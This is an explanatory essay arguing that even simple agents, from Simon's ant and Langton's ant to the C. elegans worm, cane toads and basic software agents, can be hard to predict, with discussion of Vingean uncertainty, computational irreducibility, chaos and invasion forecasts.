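# Why even less intelligent systems are hard to predict in complex real-world environments

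## The claim and the terms it needs

Animals, simple programs and machines that do most things worse than a person can still act in ways that nobody foresaw, especially in surroundings as varied as a street or a market. Discussions of unpredictable artificial intelligence mostly concern systems that are, or might one day be, smarter than people, so this claim is less familiar. It also contradicts the common assumption that a system will not surprise people who are cleverer than it or who built it. The claim matters in practice because people release less capable systems all the time, and base that decision partly on a forecast of how the systems will behave.

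An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Toads, trading programs and language models that can use software tools are all agents. Calling something an agent doesn't imply that it has free will or can be blamed for what it does.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim in its present form goes back to Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, published there, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) called an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

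An agent is usually hard to predict because it is cleverer than the person predicting it. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might also find strategies people did not expect by searching a part of the option space that they handle badly, while "still being dumber or less competent overall than a human". He added that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

The Arbital argument is little more than a few sentences that establish a possibility and a brief mention of some anecdotes. Four years later, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took it up in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), a paper mainly devoted to a proof about smarter-than-human systems. He wrote that narrow AI systems that are "subhuman" in a general sense may be unpredictable too. His support for that claim is the Arbital passage, so the two sources count as one.

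Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability is more useful. He calls a system unpredictable when nobody can precisely and consistently foresee its specific actions, even knowing its final goals. He adds that statistical forecasts may still do better than chance. This sets a low bar for calling something unpredictable. Weather easily qualifies, even though forecasts are good enough that it makes sense to take an umbrella when rain is forecast.

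"Less intelligent" is also ambiguous, because a system can be less intelligent than a person overall but better at a particular task. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. It was less intelligent overall than any of its programmers, but far better than they were at chess. If it surprised them, that is poor evidence for the more interesting claim, which is that agents can surprise people who could have done the same task better themselves.

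### The better-known claim about stronger agents

Vingean unpredictability means being unable to foresee an agent's exact actions because it chooses better than the forecaster does. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor returned it, saying that nobody could write that story.

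Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, greater confidence in the program's strength means greater confidence about how the game will end. The argument that a stronger player's moves cannot be foreseen, whether or not it is sound, does not apply to weaker agents. A grandmaster could foresee a beginner's every move without contradiction, because copying those moves would not improve her play. If a weaker agent is hard to predict, the difficulty must have some other source. Nobody can count on a beginner to win, so a spectator may be unable to predict either the moves or the result.

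Systems can also be hard to predict because working out consequences takes effort, a point Alan Turing made long before anyone wrote about uncontainability. Ada Lovelace had remarked that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a calculating machine designed in the nineteenth century, could not originate anything. Turing (1950) answered a variant of this remark, that a machine can never take people by surprise. No machine of the time was more intelligent than Turing, yet he replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect or had calculated in a hurry. He traced the opposite view to the false assumption that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

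Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number. This is a different kind of difficulty, because the observer doesn't have the program. Turing did, and with enough patience he could have computed any output himself.

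### Acts, outcomes and rates

Whether an agent is predictable depends largely on what one is trying to predict. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a local friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each junction, he can't tell whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, so he would usually be wrong if he tried to predict the friend's next act. Yet he can confidently predict the outcome, that the drive will end at the airport, before he even gets into the car. He needs no map or starting address for this, only the knowledge that his friend wants to get there and knows the city well enough to do so.

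The essay's example can be extended beyond what the essay covers. Suppose the friend drives visitors to the airport a hundred times a year, and someone who has kept a record of the trips predicts that about five of next year's passengers will miss their flights. She cannot say which five. She has predicted a rate, meaning how often something will happen over many occasions. She could do this from her record without a map or any insight into the friend's motives, but she needs next year's roads to resemble last year's. If the city closes a bridge, her forecast may fail even though the friend is as willing and able as before.

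A reader commenting under the essay objected that none of this was mysterious, and gave a thermostat as an example. If it is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is predictable indefinitely, but the times when the heating comes on are not, because they depend on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The objection is a good one, since a thermostat has virtually no intelligence and only outside conditions make its actions hard to predict.

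A good forecast of a system's actions does not always give a good forecast of the outcome. In a thought experiment from Arbital, a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs at every turn, but her forecast of the game's outcome is very different, because Deep Blue selects its moves to win and RandomBlue does not. An unexpected move is probably a good one if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

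For many purposes, people don't need to predict a system's individual acts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that, for AI systems in general, it can make more sense to forecast measurable results, such as performance or safety, than a full trace of behaviour. For example, a city that licenses a fleet of driverless cars wants to know how many crashes to expect and has little use for a list of lane changes. But an expected rate is less reassuring when a single act can do irreversible damage.

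### Open environments

The thermostat's problem is a general one, and its best-known illustration comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he describes an ant crossing a beach that wind and waves have shaped. The ant angles across a small, steep dune, goes around a pebble, stops to meet another ant, and gets home by a halting, crooked route. Simon sketches the path and shows it to a friend without saying what made it. It could be the track of a skier on a rocky slope or a sailboat tacking upwind among islands.

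The ant knows roughly where home is, but it cannot see far, so it deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. Simon hypothesized that the ant, as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that the complexity of its path largely reflects the complexity of the beach. He called this an empirical hypothesis, which can be tested by checking whether a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around obstacles that won't move, would account for the ant's behavior. He thought that a small machine with those rules might behave much as the ant does, and that another small creature with its home in the same spot might well follow a similar path.

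Simon saw this as encouraging for science, and he proposed the same hypothesis for human thinking. It is less encouraging for forecasters because, if he is right, even someone who knows everything about the ant cannot predict its path without a map of the beach.

Suppose an agent meets thirty situations in a day, each of which can go one of two ways. For example, a pedestrian waits or steps off the kerb, or a customer pays or haggles. A forecaster who knows the agent's rule can say exactly what it will do in either version of each situation, but there are still 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible days. Reading through them at one a second would take her thirty-four years, and she still would not know which one would happen tomorrow.

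However, the number of possible days is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it may seem. Suppose each situation goes the usual way nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all thirty do so on a given day is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so a forecast of the whole sequence will nearly always be wrong somewhere. But at least twenty-four of the thirty will go the usual way on about 97 days in 100, so the rate is much easier to predict than the exact sequence. Many of the billion possible days will also have the same outcome, just as the different drives all end at the airport.

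The calculation also assumes that someone has a list of the thirty situations. In an open environment nobody has such a list, because the possible situations are too many and too varied to write down in advance. Turing gave an everyday example of this too. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal may show both together. The driver might decide that stopping is safest, but stopping might then cause another difficulty. Turing thought it impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, even just those arising from traffic lights.

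A simple agent can still operate in an open environment. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, the computational social scientist Iyad Rahwan described a washing machine as a fairly closed system, since engineers can describe most of its functions and malfunctions precisely. He contrasted it with a very simple program that repeats other people's posts on a social network. The program is hardly more intelligent, but its effects become much harder to foresee from its design once it interacts with people and other programs.

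This difficulty differs from cognitive uncontainability, which concerns the agent's options and arises in rich domains. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes these as domains whose search space is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and whose known mechanics set no easy limits on what an agent could achieve. The scale runs from noughts and crosses on paper, at the poor end, to the real world, at the rich end. Simon's ant has so few options that a child could list them, but its path is still hard to foresee because of the beach. So a weaker agent can be hard to predict because it finds a strategy the forecaster would never have considered, which is the possibility Yudkowsky raised, or because it follows a simple rule through surroundings she does not know. His entry barely covers the second case, which may well be more common.

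### Studying machines as animals

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*, argues that an agent's behaviour depends so much on its surroundings that people who study it in isolation will miss much of what it does. The 23 authors, from fields as far apart as robotics and anthropology, used "AI agents" loosely to cover both simple and complex algorithms.

Outsiders often cannot predict a system's behaviour by reading its code, because companies keep the code and training data secret. Even short, open code may not help much, because training can turn a simple specification into a model that its own makers struggle to interpret. Someone who understood the model would still need to understand the environment it acts in, including the other agents there. The agent may also change that environment, which makes its later behaviour even harder to predict.

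Biologists have long been in this position with animals, and "Machine behaviour" borrows a scheme from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual acquires it, what function it has in the present environment, and how it evolved. The same questions apply to a driverless car. Its mechanism includes the resolution of its sensors and the accuracy of its steering as well as its driving policy. It keeps developing after it is sold, whenever the maker updates its software. Buyers exert a kind of selection, since a car that does not put its own passengers first may sell badly. Its evolution differs from an animal's because one update can change millions of cars at once.

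Watching machines in use is particularly good for finding how often different outcomes occur. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Rahwan imagined that driverless cars had eliminated some 90 per cent of fatal accidents, and that among the remaining deaths one maker's cars killed far fewer passengers but twice as many pedestrians. Engineers who certify each car against a benchmark could miss this pattern, but someone counting deaths would find it without knowing how the cars work. The drawback is that the pattern can be found only after the deaths have happened.

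*Machine behaviour* sets out a research agenda and does not test any forecasts. Its strongest claim on the subject is that agents can show novel behaviours that are "impossible to predict with precision", and the one study it cites there is about machine trading in financial markets. It also acknowledges that researchers can take apart and modify AI systems far more easily than most living things, which helps with prediction. Researchers can often run a copy of a system beforehand too, but how much this helps depends on how closely the test situations match the real ones. Later papers have called for similar research on newer kinds of AI agent. One of them, *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), urges attention to what agents do in practice as well as what their designers intended.

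The claim that weaker agents are hard to predict needs better evidence than a collection of odd incidents, because odd behaviour also surprises people who never tried to predict it. For each case, we need to know what someone forecast beforehand, and whether it was an act, an outcome or a rate. We can then compare the forecast with what happened and, where they differ, look for the missing knowledge. This may be a fact about the agent, a fact about its surroundings, or a consequence of known facts that nobody had worked out. Studying the agent more will help a forecaster who misunderstood it, but not one who lacked information about its surroundings.

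## Langton's ant and the nematode worm: agents whose construction is fully known

Someone who knew everything about Simon's ant would still need a map of the beach to predict its path. Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Chris Langton devised in 1986, takes away that difficulty. It exists only in a computer model, its beach is an endless grid of white squares, and it follows two rules:

- On a white square, it turns right, paints the square black and moves forward one square.
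- On a black square, it turns left, paints the square white and moves forward one square.

The ant counts as an agent because it senses its square's colour and responds to it. Both the ant and its surroundings are fully known. The table lists the ant's first ten moves, starting from the square (0, 0) and facing north. Each pair of numbers gives a square's position as the number of squares east, then north, of the start.

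| Move | Square | Colour found | Turn | New heading | Colour left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | white | right | east | black |
| 2 | (1, 0) | white | right | south | black |
| 3 | (1, −1) | white | right | west | black |
| 4 | (0, −1) | white | right | north | black |
| 5 | (0, 0) | black | left | west | white |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | white | right | north | black |
| 7 | (−1, 1) | white | right | east | black |
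| 8 | (0, 1) | white | right | south | black |
| 9 | (0, 0) | white | right | west | black |
| 10 | (−1, 0) | black | left | south | white |

The ant's first four moves leave a block of four black squares and bring it back to where it began. That square is now black, so the ant turns left for the first time. After eight moves it is back at the start again, surrounded by six black squares in a pattern that looks the same when rotated 180 degrees. From the fifth move on, the ant's next turn can depend on what it did earlier, so a forecaster has to keep track of the color of every square it has visited.

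According to *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, by Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, the pattern stays more or less symmetric for about 500 steps. The ant then wanders seemingly at random for about 10,000 steps, leaving an irregular blot. Suddenly it starts to repeat a 104-step cycle that shifts it diagonally across the grid, although neither rule contains the number 104 or anything about diagonals. The repeated cycle builds a straight "highway" that never ends.

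According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), a mathematician who had never seen the ant could not say where it would end up without simulating it step by step. This is plausible, but the mathematician is hypothetical, and a recorded forecast would be stronger evidence. The answer is also quick to find, since a computer can run 10,000 steps in a fraction of a second.

### What is proved about the ant

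Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved in 1992 that the ant never stays within a bounded area, whatever pattern of black and white it starts on. If it did stay inside a finite region forever, it would visit some squares infinitely often and eventually visit no others. From then on, it could enter and leave the corner square, the rightmost in the top row of those squares, only by its left or lower side.

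The ant makes a quarter turn on every move, so its moves alternate between north–south and east–west. The squares it stands on alternate too, like the colours of a chessboard. The ant therefore always enters the corner square from the same side, and it must make the same turn every time to stay inside the region. But each visit changes the square's colour, so on the next visit the ant turns the other way and leaves the region.

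This is a forecast of an outcome, like the forecast that a drive will end at the airport. It holds for every starting pattern and doesn't require running the ant, but it doesn't specify which way the ant will go or when.

Gajardo and colleagues proved that the ant can be made to compute. They arranged black and white squares into small mazes that act as logic gates. In the maze for NOT, the ant first visits an input square. If that square stands for "false", the ant then passes through the output square and flips it to "true" on its way out. If the input stands for "true", the ant goes straight to the exit and the output stays "false". With similar mazes for AND, and for copying and crossing signals, they could make the ant work through any logical circuit, row by row.

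Deciding whether an ant that starts from a finite pattern will ever reach a given square is at least as hard as working out what an arbitrary circuit will output. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that even a huge number of processors working in parallel would not speed this up much in general.

Gajardo and colleagues also showed that the ant can carry out any computation. Their proof uses infinitely many copies of a circuit on the grid, so the starting pattern is infinite, although it has a finite description. They call this "a rather weak notion of universality".

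Nobody has proved that the highway always appears. It has appeared from every finite pattern tried so far, but *Sideways on the highways* (2025) reports little progress towards a proof or a counterexample. The same paper shows that a looser version of the conjecture fails for some similar ants whose rules use more than two colours. That makes it riskier to argue that ants following simple rules of this kind must eventually settle into regular behaviour, though it doesn't refute the conjecture about the original ant.

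If the conjecture is true, a forecaster can answer any question about a finite starting pattern by running the ant until the highway appears and extrapolating from there. But the conjecture puts no limit on how long the highway might take to appear.

### Irreducibility, halting and Rice's theorem

Once the ant is on its highway, a forecaster can find its position a billion steps later by dividing a billion by 104, multiplying the number of complete cycles by the shift in one cycle, and adding the movement from the few steps left over. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the disordered stretch before the highway. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computationally irreducible" for a process whose later states cannot be found faster than by running it step by step.

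The ant looks irreducible in its disordered phase, but no one has proved that it is. Irreducibility also makes sense only for a whole family of starting patterns, because for a single pattern, such as the all-white grid, anyone can store the ant's first 10,000 positions and look up where it will be at any of those steps.

Predicting an irreducible system takes a lot of computation, but it is possible. Someone who runs a copy of the system faster than the original can see what the original will do. This works for Langton's ant because the grid is part of the model. It works less well for a program that reacts to customers or traffic, because the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and they have not arrived yet.

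Turing proved a stronger kind of limit in 1936. He showed that no method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop at once if the checker predicted that it would never stop. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

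In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do, rather than how their code is written. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a feature of input–output behaviour and others lack it, no single method can determine, for every program, whether it has that feature. One such feature is answering "sell" for at least one input.

These limits apply to the ant because it can simulate any computer. No method can answer every question about where it will go from every infinite starting pattern. Whether this is also true for finite patterns is an open question, but a proof of the highway conjecture would show that it is not.

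These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but a forecaster usually cares about one program. A program that prints a greeting and then ends, for example, will obviously stop. Turing's proof also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", and programmers use such checkers every day. The theorems also concern behaviour with no time limit. Given known inputs, anyone can find out whether a program will print "sell" within its next million steps by running it for a million steps. So neither theorem shows that a particular trading program or robot is unpredictable. Showing that requires looking at the program and at the forecast people want.

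### Coarser forecasts of irreducible systems

A system with no shortcut at the level of single steps may still have one at a coarser level. In *Computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such shortcuts in elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update at once, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules produce patterns as disorderly as the ant's.

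Israeli and Goldenfeld used coarse-graining, which groups neighbouring cells into blocks and replaces each block with a single cell. They then searched for a new rule to run on the shortened row. Shortening the row and then applying the new rule once had to give exactly the same result as running the original for several steps and then shortening the row. They found such rules for automata in all of Wolfram's classes of behaviour, from the simplest to the most complex. At least one of those automata can carry out any computation, so in general nobody can predict its fine detail without running it.

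A coarse forecast discards information, and the forecaster can't choose which information it keeps. A perfect rule for blocks of cells may not help her find the colour of one particular cell. The result still shows that an irreducible system isn't necessarily unpredictable. Whether it can be predicted depends on the question. For example, we can prove that Langton's ant will leave any bounded area, but we have to compute its position at step 5,000.

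### A worm with a published wiring diagram

Langton's ant has no body, and a forecaster can know its state exactly. Its nearest equivalent among animals is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have known the connections between them since 1986. Yet as of March 2023, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm, according to *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group attributes this partly to a lack of funding, so the failure is weaker evidence of difficulty than thirty-seven years of trying suggests.

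A wiring diagram is also an incomplete account of how the worm is built. It shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't establish how strongly a signal will pass between them or whether it will excite or inhibit the next neuron. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) tested how much the diagram leaves out. The researchers used light to activate individual neurons and measured how the other neurons in the worm's head responded. They then compared their measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons with predictions from the anatomy.

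The signals differed from the predictions, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to other neurons without passing through any connection on the map. The team confirmed this by studying mutant worms in which this release is impaired. Some of these molecular signals act in less than a second. The team's atlas of measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the anatomical models did.

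This is a fairer test than the missing simulation because it compares a definite prediction with the result. The missing fact was about the worm itself, so studying the worm further helped. The case also shows that the phrase "fully known" can mislead. For decades the worm was the only animal with a complete wiring diagram, but the diagram was complete only as a list of connections.

### Measuring how fast forecasts of the worm go bad

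One can also try to predict the worm's movements without modelling its neurons. Its shape on a flat plate is easy to describe because it is mathematically just a curve, as the physicist Tosif Ahamed explains in *Mapping the chaos of movement*, a news release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. Stephens, Johnson-Kerner and colleagues (2008) found in *Dimensionality and Dynamics in the Behavior of C. elegans* that four numbers capture 95 per cent of the variation in that shape. Each number gives the strength of one basic bend, and adding the bends together approximates the worm's posture.

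In *Capturing the Continuous Complexity of Behavior in C. elegans* (2019; published in *Nature Physics* in 2021), Ahamed, Costa and Stephens asked how long a forecast of the worm's posture stays accurate. They used 35-minute recordings of twelve worms crawling freely on a plate, at 16 frames a second. In each frame, they measured the angle of the body at 100 points and reduced these measurements to five numbers.

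A single posture isn't enough for a forecast because it doesn't show which way the worm is moving. The team joined each frame to its neighbours in windows of 12 frames, or three-quarters of a second, and reduced each window to seven numbers. They chose 12 frames and seven numbers because those values gave the best predictions. To predict what a worm would do next, they found other moments in its recording when it had been in nearly the same state, and averaged what it had done after those moments.

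The worms' movement showed plenty of regularity. The seven numbers fell into groups corresponding to crawling forwards, crawling backwards and turning. Longer routines also recurred, such as backing up, bending deeply and setting off again. One worm repeated such a sequence almost exactly at different times.

But two nearly identical stretches of movement soon drifted apart, and the gap between them grew exponentially at first. The rate of this growth is called a Lyapunov exponent, and a system has one for each independent direction in which its state can vary. Small differences grow in directions with a positive exponent and shrink in directions with a negative one. The worm had two clearly positive exponents, 0.66 and 0.29 per second. The sum of all its exponents was negative, which is why the worm keeps returning to the same few kinds of movement even though no two cycles are quite alike.

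An exponent of 0.66 per second means that a small error in the worm's starting posture roughly doubles every second. From this one can work out the prediction horizon. If the starting error is δ₀, the error after a time t is about

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt).

Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster will tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, so Δ = δ₀ × e^(λT). Dividing by δ₀ and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

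T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

If the tolerated error is ten times the starting error, the horizon is ln(10)/0.66, or about 3.5 seconds. If a better microscope makes the starting error ten times smaller, the ratio becomes 100 and the horizon doubles to 7 seconds. Another tenfold improvement brings it to 10.5 seconds. Each tenfold improvement adds ln(10)/λ, about 3.5 seconds for this worm, however good the measurement already is.

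A watch's error, by contrast, grows steadily. If it loses one second a day, it will be a minute slow after 60 days, or after 600 days if it is made ten times more accurate. For the worm, a forecast one minute ahead would need a starting error about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ times smaller than the tolerated one. Taking the formula literally, keeping the forecast error to a tenth of a millimetre would require measuring the worm's position to within a distance millions of times smaller than a proton.

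The formula is only a rough guide. The exponent is an average, and errors grow faster during some of the worm's movements than others. The growth also eventually stops, because two postures can differ only so much. Once the error is as large as the difference between two postures picked at random, the forecast is no better than a guess from averages. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has a perfect model of how the worm moves, and the horizon would be shorter with a worse one.

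### Chaos or noise

A system is chaotic if fixed laws determine its behaviour but small errors grow in this way. The worm might instead be noisy, switching at random between a few set routines. Ahamed and colleagues argued that much of the variation is deterministic. As part of their evidence, they measured how quickly similar movements separate and also estimated the exponent from the loops that the worm almost repeats. Both methods gave about the same rate. This is decent evidence for chaos, but it does not rule out some noise as well, and recordings of a living animal always contain measurement error.

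Whether the worm is chaotic or random makes only a small difference to a forecaster. Better measurement would extend her forecast by a few seconds if the worm is chaotic, and not at all if its turns depend on pure chance.

Later estimates of the exponents are broadly similar. Kawano, Soroka and Stephens (2026), in *Optimizing Reservoir Computing for Reconstructing Ergodic Properties*, used a very different method and got 0.79 and 0.38 per second. Their range for the larger exponent is 0.51 to 0.96, so a tenfold better measurement might extend the prediction by 2.4 to 4.5 seconds. Their result is not an independent replication, since Stephens worked on both this study and the earlier one, and the recordings come from the same collection. Tzepos and Magnes (2025), in *Examining the evolution of phase-space elements for C.elegans locomotion*, studied how the worms scatter light. They also found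 two positive exponents, 0.860 and 0.389, which is better support because both the researchers and the technique were different.

AI Impacts argues that chaos limits every forecaster, however intelligent. Most children can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess is too hard for people to play perfectly, but greater intelligence helps. In pinball, no intelligence could plan a shot that bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, because tiny errors grow with every bounce. Similarly, a cleverer forecaster with the same microscope would still lose track of the worm within seconds. Vingean unpredictability is different because it would disappear if the forecaster were clever enough.

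### What remains predictable about the worm

Kawano and colleagues were mainly interested in how predicting the next few moments differs from getting the long-run pattern right. They used reservoir computing, which feeds a recording into a large network with fixed random connections and fits only the final step, from the network to the prediction, to the data. The network then takes its own predictions as input. Researchers usually tune such a network to keep its forecasts accurate for as long as possible.

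The team tested this practice on the logistic map, a one-line formula for population growth that behaves chaotically. One network's predictions stayed close to the true values for about three times 1/λ, a respectable horizon, but when it ran on its own it got wrong how often each value occurs over the long run. So for the worm, Kawano and colleagues tuned their networks to match how often the animal adopts each combination of bends. After they excluded networks that generated chaos of their own, the model reproduced the worm's long-run mix of postures, though its exponents still imply that exact postures become unpredictable within seconds.

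As with the cellular automata, forecasters can predict the worm's behavior over longer periods by giving up detail. *A Markovian dynamics for Caenorhabditis elegans behavior across scales* groups the worm's movements into states and gives the probability of switching from one to another, which depends only on the current state. This approach covers both movements that last about a second and the much longer pattern in which a worm runs straight, then reverses and turns in a new direction.

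Some individual acts are also easy to predict. Stephens and colleagues found that a worm's response to a weak pulse of heat is rapid and almost completely deterministic. In the experiment that Ahamed and colleagues analysed, a laser warmed the heads of 92 worms by about half a degree for a tenth of a second. On average the worms backed away, turned and went off in another direction. Stephens and colleagues also steered a worm in real time by matching the heat pulses to its posture. Because they could keep watching the worm and correcting its course, they needed to predict its movements only a short time ahead.

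The worms' surroundings in these 35-minute recordings were very plain. The experimenters first washed the worms to remove the bacteria they eat, and used a copper ring to keep the worms on the plate. In soil, a worm also runs into food, predators and other worms, so a forecaster would need to know its surroundings too, as with Simon's ant.

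## Cane toads in Australia: forecasts about a released animal

The cane toad is a large, poisonous species from Central and South America. Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, collected about a hundred in Hawaii and brought them to an enclosure near Cairns in 1935. According to Downie (2023), they produced 62,000 toadlets. The surrounding country was full of animals that had never encountered a toad. Officials and biologists have made forecasts about the toads ever since, many of them specific enough to check.

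### What people expected in 1935

The toads were meant to eat the greyback cane beetle, a native insect whose grubs feed on the roots of sugar cane. The idea came from a 1932 sugar conference in Puerto Rico, where Raquel Dexter presented a paper on using toads against beetles. By the time Mungomery sailed, growers believed that toads had solved similar problems in Puerto Rico, Hawaii and the Philippines, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. Australians had also recently seen an imported moth destroy the prickly-pear cactus overrunning their farmland.

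So the forecast outcome was fewer beetles and no harm to anything else. The evidence was thin. Dexter's dissections showed that toads in Puerto Rico ate beetles, but not that they made beetles scarce. Grubs did become less common there after the toads arrived, but the historian Nigel Turvey attributes the decline to something else, according to a blog post by jpbenney (2017). The Bureau had not determined whether the toads would eat Queensland's beetles, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*.

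As the toads arrived, a Rockhampton newspaper identified the weak point in the plan to use them against greyback beetles. *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012), a history of the toad in the press, quotes the report. The report said that Puerto Rican beetles went back into the soil every morning, passing the toads on the way. Greybacks, however, stay in the trees for about 14 days after they first emerge and come down only to lay eggs. The newspaper still hoped for the best and saw no reason to think the toad would become a pest.

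Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, was the only opponent to make his views public. He pointed out that the toad had no enemies, ate everything and bred all year, and warned that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Other scientists dismissed his fears as "biologically impossible", according to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*. The federal health department banned further releases in late 1935, but the prime minister lifted the ban within months under pressure from Queensland.

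Froggatt's warning was right, but it was hard to get wrong, because he said only what "may" happen and didn't predict how fast the toad would spread or over what area. He based it on ordinary facts about the toad that his opponents could also have considered.

### Why the beetles survived

Toads live on the ground, but greyback grubs live under it and the adult beetles spend most of their time above it. By 1947 the Bureau's director, Arthur Bell, conceded that the toad "had not been of much use in attacking cane beetles", though he praised it for killing other pests.

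*A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, 2020) was the first study to measure the toads' effect on the crop, and it found no significant rise in sugar production after the release. It suggests that the toads may even have helped the beetles by eating ants that prey on them and fatally poisoning monitor lizards that do the same. Rodents, which can eat toads safely and also eat cane, became more common. This explanation is tentative, but the beetles survived, and *Transcriptomics Reveal Several Novel Viruses from Canegrubs* still lists the greyback beetle among the most damaging pests of Australian cane.

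Anyone who read the Rockhampton paper could have worked out in 1935 that the toads would rarely meet the beetles. It would have been much harder to predict the effects on ants, lizards and rodents, because that required knowing what each species ate and how the poison would affect it.

### A front that sped up

In 1947 officials doubted that cane toads could have reached Brisbane, because they thought southern Queensland was too dry for the toads to breed in any numbers. By 2006 the toads had spread past Brisbane and were living about 300 kilometres north of Sydney.

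In *A Toad More Traveled*, Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2008) reconstructed the toads' spread from 1,911 dated sightings. The toads first advanced 10 to 15 kilometres a year along the east coast, then up to 30 around the Gulf of Carpentaria, and up to 60 as they neared the west of the Northern Territory. The National Museum of Australia puts the current westward advance at 40 to 60 kilometres a year.

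In 1985 the biologists Freeland and Martin forecast that cane toads would reach the western Northern Territory in 2027, assuming a constant rate of advance. The toads arrived in 2006, in half the predicted time.

The toads' spread sped up on the north-western route and slowed down on the route south, so a single constant rate for the whole continent would have been wrong in both places. On the north-western route, the distance they had covered grew roughly as time to the power 1.63, so doubling the time more than tripled the distance. On the route south the power was 0.66, and doubling the time added only about 58 per cent. A constant rate had been a reasonable assumption. In the standard model of an invasion, animals wander at random through uniform country, which makes the edge of their range advance steadily, and this model had worked well for muskrats in Europe and sea otters in California.

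### How spreading produces faster spreaders

The spread accelerated partly because the toads changed. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006) reported in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, published in *Nature*, that toads at the invasion front had longer legs and moved faster than those behind them.

Later work complicates the earlier account of leg length. According to *It is lonely at the front*, leg length relative to body size first fell as toads crossed Australia, and rose again only among those at the front. In *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010) found that toads at the front had more endurance than toads from a long-colonised area but were no faster. Toads at the front cover more ground because they move more often, go further each time and keep to straighter paths.

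Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) call the main mechanism "spatial sorting" in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*. Suppose 1,000 toads set out westwards from one pond. Of these, 900 travel 10 kilometres a year and 100 travel 30, for an average of 12. After a year, only the 100 far travellers have reached the 30-kilometre mark. Toads can mate only with toads nearby, so the far travellers breed with one another.

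Young toads inherit their parents' tendency to travel, but not exactly. Some travel 25 kilometres a year and others 35. The faster ones soon end up alone at the front, where they breed with each other, and some of their young travel further still. This process, called spatial sorting, differs from ordinary natural selection because the front keeps speeding up even if the toads that travel furthest have no more offspring than the others. A forecaster who measured the toads at the pond would have had the correct average, 12 kilometres a year, but the forecast would have fallen further behind the front with every generation.

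Natural selection probably adds to the effect. Toads at the front have few rivals for food and so can have more young, according to *Cane toad evolution* on the research group's website, Cane Toads in Oz.

All of this depends on toads inheriting their travelling habits. *The accelerating anuran* compared toads from the invasion front with toads from long-settled areas, all raised in captivity under the same conditions, and still found differences in how they moved. According to a University of Waikato blog, Brown, Phillips and Shine (2014) also found that offspring travelled in paths about as straight as their parents'.

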